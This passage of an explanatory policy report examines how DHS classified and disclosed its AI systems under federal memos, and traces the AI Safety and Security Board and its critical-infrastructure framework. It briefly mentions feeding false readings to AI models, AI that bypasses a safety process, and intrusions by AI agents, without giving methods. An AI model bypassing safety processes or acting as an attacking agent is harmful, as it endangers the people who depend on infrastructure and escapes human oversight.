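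Hysen concluded that the RCA was not AI. It automated rules that ICE staff had previously worked through on paper forms, and did not learn from data. DHS therefore left it out of the inventory, and the minimum practices did not apply to it.

If Hysen's description is accurate, he read the memo correctly. Shah calls the RCA "seemingly" powered by AI but offers no evidence that it learns from data. However, she describes it as the program that hosts Hurricane Score. If the score feeds into the RCA's recommendations, the two needed a joint review, but Hysen discussed them separately.

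The problem is that agencies following the memo must consider a system's technique before its effects on people. This order can be defended because people can read fixed rules and correct them line by line, and because without the exclusion the memo might have covered almost any government software that applies a formula. But fixed rules can give too much weight to an old conviction or work against one nationality. M-24-10 did not require the RCA to undergo the kind of bias test that Hurricane Score had lacked, though Hysen noted that the department's ordinary privacy, civil rights and IT oversight still applied.

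Shah also found that DHS had marked some systems in the inventory as retired. This suggested that DHS had stopped using them, when it had only decided that they were not AI.

### What the public could check

Hysen had expected disclosure to be difficult. In March 2024 he said that what it takes to earn public trust in AI often "runs counter to how law enforcement and security agencies generally tend to operate", according to FedScoop's *AI transparency creates ‘big cultural challenge’ for parts of DHS*. He wanted staff to consider privacy, civil rights and transparency from the start, not after a system was finished.

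CBP's entries that December support his claim. M-24-10 required agencies to describe each impacting system's risks and how they managed them. For every impacting system without an extension, CBP gave the same few sentences, saying that it had identified and mitigated the risks and that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". These systems made up a third of DHS's deployed impacting systems. They included CBP One, the phone app migrants used to seek asylum appointments. DHS had published extensive details of the app's AI in a privacy assessment a few months earlier, so secrecy is a weak explanation for that entry's lack of detail.

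New America found that DHS had left three important questions, on adverse impact, demographic disparities and appeals, blank in 90 percent of cases. Most of those blanks could belong to systems with lighter obligations, because about 20 of the 198 use cases had answers and only 24 deployed systems both counted as affecting rights or safety and were past the deadline without an extension. The finding on appeals is more serious, because New America found no use case that offered people a way to contest a decision.

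The five extensions raised a different issue. They covered these systems:

| System | User | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBP Translate | CBP | Informal conversations with people who speak other languages |
| Babel | CBP | Searching social media and other open sources about people already of interest |
| Fivecast ONYX | CBP | The same kind of search |
| Passive Body Scanner | CBP | Finding objects concealed on pedestrians |
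| Video Analysis Tool | HSI | Extracting faces from video evidence |

The Brennan Center researchers complained that the inventory gave no proper reason for the extensions. Hysen explained in his post that the group needed extensions because DHS was still waiting for information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. He did not explain why each system was important enough to keep running in the meantime. The missing information about accuracy is worrying, since an officer could pat someone down because of the scanner's result.

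### High-impact AI after Hysen

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with OMB memo M-25-21, which merged the rights and safety groups into a single category, "high-impact" AI. The new memo kept most of the structure, including the presumed categories, the chief AI officer's power to rule systems out and the phrase "a principal basis". It also kept impact assessments, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the memo did not repeat the explicit requirement to assess whether performance differs between demographic groups. That requirement had led to the new testing of Hurricane Score.

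DHS published its first inventory under the new memo in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* gives the breakdown, which one can set beside Hysen's:

| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active use cases | 158 | 205 |
| Classed as impacting or high-impact | 39 (25%) | 51 (25%) |
| In a presumed category but ruled out | 27 (17%) | 46 (22%) |

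DHS ruled out a larger share than before, while the share under the stricter rules stayed the same. For most of the 46, the department reasoned much as Hysen had about the towers, saying that the AI supported a decision but was not its principal basis. One of them is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants so that ICE officers can find people. DHS ruled it out because it produces only addresses, which officers then check. As DHS describes it, the tool makes no prediction about the person and doesn't automatically send officers out, so it would probably have passed Hysen's two conditions as well. The objection to the towers also applies to ELITE, because the addresses determine whose homes officers visit.

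Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring high-impact systems into compliance with the minimum practices or stop using them. DHS did not post its updated AI inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. CBP had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the risk information it had previously published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Other entries improved. TSA upgraded a screening tool to high-impact, and ICE fully described a high-impact translation service for immigration interviews. This appears to be the tool that DHS had decided in December 2024 did not affect rights or safety, a decision that the Brennan Center researchers criticised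 the following month. ICE had by then been using it for a year while the inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

The department still does not class the towers as high-impact because, according to its updated inventory as quoted by Froude, the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". ICE had classed Hurricane Score as high-impact, which was the clearest example of the test working, but it has since retired the system.

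It is less clear what happened to the five systems that received extensions. The extensions were due to end on December 1, 2025, and Hysen had said that CBP would drop Fivecast ONYX that year to save money. DHS retired four systems between January and July 2026, but none of the five was among them, and FedScoop does not mention them among the systems that were reclassified.

GAO recommended in December 2023 that DHS fill in all the required information in its inventory, and found gaps in the department's list for that year, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. GAO did not check whether the systems worked.

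Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have still failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The completed entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-scanning app, gives the public little information. DHS classes the app as high-impact, but by January 2026 ICE had been using it for eight months without a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. In the updated inventory, ICE says it has sufficient protocols for monitoring harm to privacy and civil rights, but it gives no results or error rate. It also says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models that do the matching.

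## AI in critical infrastructure and the AI Safety and Security Board

Companies and local governments own most of the country's power stations, pipelines and water plants. DHS does not run this infrastructure but helps protect it, mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also defends civilian government networks. Hysen's rules for DHS staff and systems did not apply to the companies and utilities that run the infrastructure.

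By late 2024, DHS had divided the dangers of AI in infrastructure into three categories. The first is attacks that use AI, such as a hacker using a model to find flaws in a utility's software. The second is attacks on AI systems, such as feeding false readings to a model that predicts electricity demand so that the grid operator prepares for the wrong load. The third is failures of design or implementation. For example, a model that sets chemical doses at a water plant could become less accurate as the river changes. Faster patching would help against the hacker but not with the dosing model, which needs testing and a manual fallback.

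### What Hysen said about infrastructure and regulation

At the September 2023 hearing, Representative Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, asked Hysen how DHS was preparing for adversaries' increasingly powerful cyberattacks on critical systems. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Hysen said the department had been concerned about hostile use of AI against federal and infrastructure networks "for the entire Administration". He said the AI Task Force was working with CISA on how to help infrastructure organisations safeguard their uses of AI and strengthen their overall cybersecurity.

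Most of this concerns attacks that use AI, which is what Langworthy had asked about. Safeguarding an operator's own AI could cover both attacks on it and ordinary failures, but Hysen did not say which he meant or give an example. He had been far more specific about DHS's own AI, probably because CISA did most of the infrastructure work and had its own AI lead, Lisa Einstein. According to CISA, she had run its AI efforts since 2023 and later became its first chief AI officer.

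Langworthy also asked the witnesses whether regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, would succeed in Europe and the United States. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, said she did not have enough information to answer fully. Hysen said he had nothing to add on regulatory approaches: "We defer to the White House."

That was a normal answer from a department official sitting beside a White House adviser. It doesn't show whether he thought AI developers or power companies needed binding rules. His department had some part in regulation, since CISA was working on rules for reporting cyber incidents in 2024, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes.

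According to MeriTalk, Hysen argued at a Washington security conference in March 2024 that DHS would be more useful to AI safety efforts across the country if it first became good at using AI itself.

This is about half right. A power company, like DHS, buys much of its AI from suppliers. A utility buying a model to predict equipment faults should ask about its training data and accuracy before signing the contract. DHS could give that advice from experience, because it needed five extensions while waiting for vendors' answers. DHS also learned from Touchless PreCheck that one weak step can spoil a system whose main model works well. The most relevant internal project was probably CISA's pilot of AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government software, because utilities' software has flaws too.

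The claim is much weaker for AI that controls machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC), covers the systems that run essential services. Its examples of the risks include models of a physical process that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. DHS probably knows something about drift, since a model of smugglers' crossing patterns goes stale when smugglers change their habits. But a stale model at San Ysidro misses a car or delays a driver, while one that controls a substation could cut power to a neighbourhood before anyone has looked at its output. Hysen's main safeguard, an officer who considers the output before deciding, works only when there is time to do so. DHS learned nothing about this from its generative AI pilots, which involved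 only paperwork and training.

DHS also drew on other sources for its first advice to infrastructure owners and operators, the safety and security guidelines it released on April 29, 2024. CISA led work on the guidelines. According to IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, CISA analysed AI risk assessments from the federal agencies responsible for each sector and from independent regulators, and DHS added existing government policy. CISA could have done that analysis without being good at running AI itself.

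The guidelines follow the NIST risk management framework and have four parts, which SC Media lists as "govern, map, measure, manage". Roughly, this means an operator makes someone responsible for AI risk, works out where it uses AI and what could go wrong, tests for those problems, and decides which to deal with first. The DHS (2024) release quotes Mayorkas, CISA's director Jen Easterly and the official responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction, but does not mention Hysen.

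### The board

President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed Mayorkas to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. DHS announced the board on April 26, 2024, in a release that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted as *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). According to Thropp's *DHS Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), Mayorkas selected the 22 members and was to chair the board.

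The board could only advise. It was meant to recommend ways for infrastructure companies to use AI safely and prepare for AI-related disruptions. It was also meant to give DHS, those companies and AI developers a place to share information about security risks. DHS planned a first meeting in early May and quarterly meetings after that.

| Group | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Chief executives of technology companies (10) | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
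| Chief executives of other companies (3) | Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman, Occidental Petroleum |
| Public officials (3) | Arati Prabhakar; Maryland's governor, Wes Moore; Seattle's mayor, Bruce Harrell |
| Civil rights, advocacy and research (6) | Maya Wiley, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Damon Hewitt, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; Alexandra Reeve Givens, Center for Democracy & Technology; Rumman Chowdhury, Humane Intelligence; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford; Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution |

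Hysen was not a member of the board. The announcement mentions him once, as the department's first chief AI officer, in a passage about the AI Task Force. He said little in public about the board, and Mayorkas made the case for it.

Critics objected mainly to the number of technology executives on the board. Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, thought the board could be a good place to share knowledge. But in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, he complained that it had no one from the open-source AI community, which publishes models for anyone to download and run. He argued that companies with closed models have a business incentive to recommend against open ones "for 'safety reasons'".

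Biometric Update's *DHS forms new board to advise on AI deployments in critical infrastructure* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Mayorkas answered the general complaint by saying that the executives "understand the mission of this board", which was not "about business development". He also said it was very important to include the developers of such a powerful tool. His second argument is better because the developers know things about their models that nobody else does, whereas the first relies only on trust in the executives.

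The board's civil rights leaders, Wiley, Hewitt and Givens, had no models to sell and could object if the companies wrote advice to suit themselves. But none of them represented open-source developers, so their presence does not answer Thacker's point. DHS had reason to take that point seriously, since HSI had found open-source models useful in its pilot. This was one case where the department's own use of AI could have informed its national advice, as Hysen had claimed it would.

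The board also lacked an executive from an electric utility, a water company, a hospital or a bank. Harrell partly filled this gap, because Seattle's city government owns its power and water utilities, and the cloud companies also count as infrastructure to some extent. Even so, water utilities could have used a seat of their own. Biometric Update noted at the time that hackers linked to the Russian state had just compromised a water facility in the American Southwest, after a series of similar attacks that officials blamed on China and Iran.

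### The framework of November 2024

The board's main product was the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure", which DHS announced on November 14, 2024. DHS developed it with the board and addressed it to five groups. The table combines the department's summary, reprinted in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), with recommendations selected by the law firm Alston & Bird.

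| Group | What DHS asked it to do |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, protect data centres, monitor for anomalies and give customers a clear way to report suspicious activity |
| AI developers | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, test for bias and failure, support independent assessments of higher-risk models and help infrastructure customers assess risks themselves |
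| Infrastructure owners and operators | Cover AI in their cybersecurity, keep people involved in consequential decisions, tell the public how they use AI, monitor its performance and share the results with developers |
| Civil society | Help to write standards, and research how to evaluate AI in infrastructure |
| Public sector | Fund research, advance safety standards through law and regulation, and avoid discriminatory uses |

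The most useful part of the framework is its division of work between developers and operators. A developer cannot see how its model behaves at a particular water plant, and the plant's staff cannot see how the developer trained it, so each may assume that the other has done the testing. The framework assigns some of the testing to each. It also covers all three categories of danger, including the failures that Hysen had barely mentioned in his testimony to Congress.

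Thacker's fear does not seem to have come true, as the department's summary contains no recommendation against open models. Some of the advice is demanding for the companies on the board, such as the call to support independent assessments. Other parts are too vague to tell whether a company has followed them. For example, developers are advised to ensure that their models reflect human values, and operators are advised to include "appropriate" human involvement, which leaves each operator to decide what is appropriate.

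The framework's main limitation is that it was voluntary. DHS acknowledged that no comprehensive regulation existed and said the framework would do much for safety "if widely adopted". Morrison Foerster contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which legally requires risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight for high-risk AI in infrastructure, with the obligations phased in over several years. DHS's own components faced a binding deadline under M-24-10 seventeen days after the announcement, while a power company could ignore the framework, even though its AI might endanger more people.

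DHS could not simply have extended Hysen's rules to companies, because M-24-10 applied only to federal agencies. Voluntary advice can still spread if customers and insurers start to expect companies to follow it, and Morrison Foerster thought in January 2025 that the framework's recommendations might become an industry standard. Within a week, the water utilities' security information-sharing group passed on the framework, which DHS intended as a living document, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024).

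### What happened after January 2025

The board lost its members less than nine months after DHS announced them. On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. In a letter posted by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), one senator called this "brash and shortsighted" and urged the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements. She instead abolished the board, effective March 7, according to DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The same notice ended seven other bodies, including the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which the government consulted infrastructure companies.

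The framework was not binding, so the new administration did not need to repeal it. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* lists it among the department's publications. But the board that had helped write it no longer existed to help update it.

The idea of a forum for developers and operators has survived, mostly outside DHS. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to set one up. The White House announced the group in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Developers and providers of essential services are to share information about software flaws that advanced models find and avoid duplicating each other's work. The group includes developers of open-source models, which would have met Thacker's objection to the earlier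 board. S&P Global describes the order's channel as a way to patch flaws before attackers can exploit them. This job is narrower than the board's, because it does little about AI that fails without an attack.

CISA has played a much smaller part than one would expect of the lead civilian cybersecurity agency. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had never replaced its chief AI officer. Other agencies got initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised fears of more powerful cyberattacks, but CISA did not. One industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". The agency has since planned to hire more than 300 people. Some experts doubted how well it protected infrastructure even before the cuts.

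This also bears on Hysen's March 2024 claim. The department's use of AI grew during 2025, while CISA was losing staff. That growth does not necessarily mean DHS was using AI better, and CISA would still need staff to pass on whatever DHS learned to a power company.

In 2025 the White House told DHS to lead a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would be the first such centre devoted to a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, as Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports.

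In July DHS introduced ANCHOR-CI, a program that lets CISA quickly call meetings with companies about new cyber threats. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop it was an open question whether the program would improve on the arrangements the administration had scrapped (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI itself a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for the sector's cybersecurity. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted a turf war over who would lead on AI security.

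So far CISA has not gained that kind of role. Its strategic plan in October mentioned AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). The following month, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the administration's new AI task force, and that experts warned that without CISA the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators.

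CISA still gives operators practical advice. In December 2026 it reported intrusions across government and critical infrastructure by AI agents, which can carry out many steps of an attack themselves. According to Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026), it urged tighter access controls and authorisation in advance so that defenders can contain an intrusion faster.
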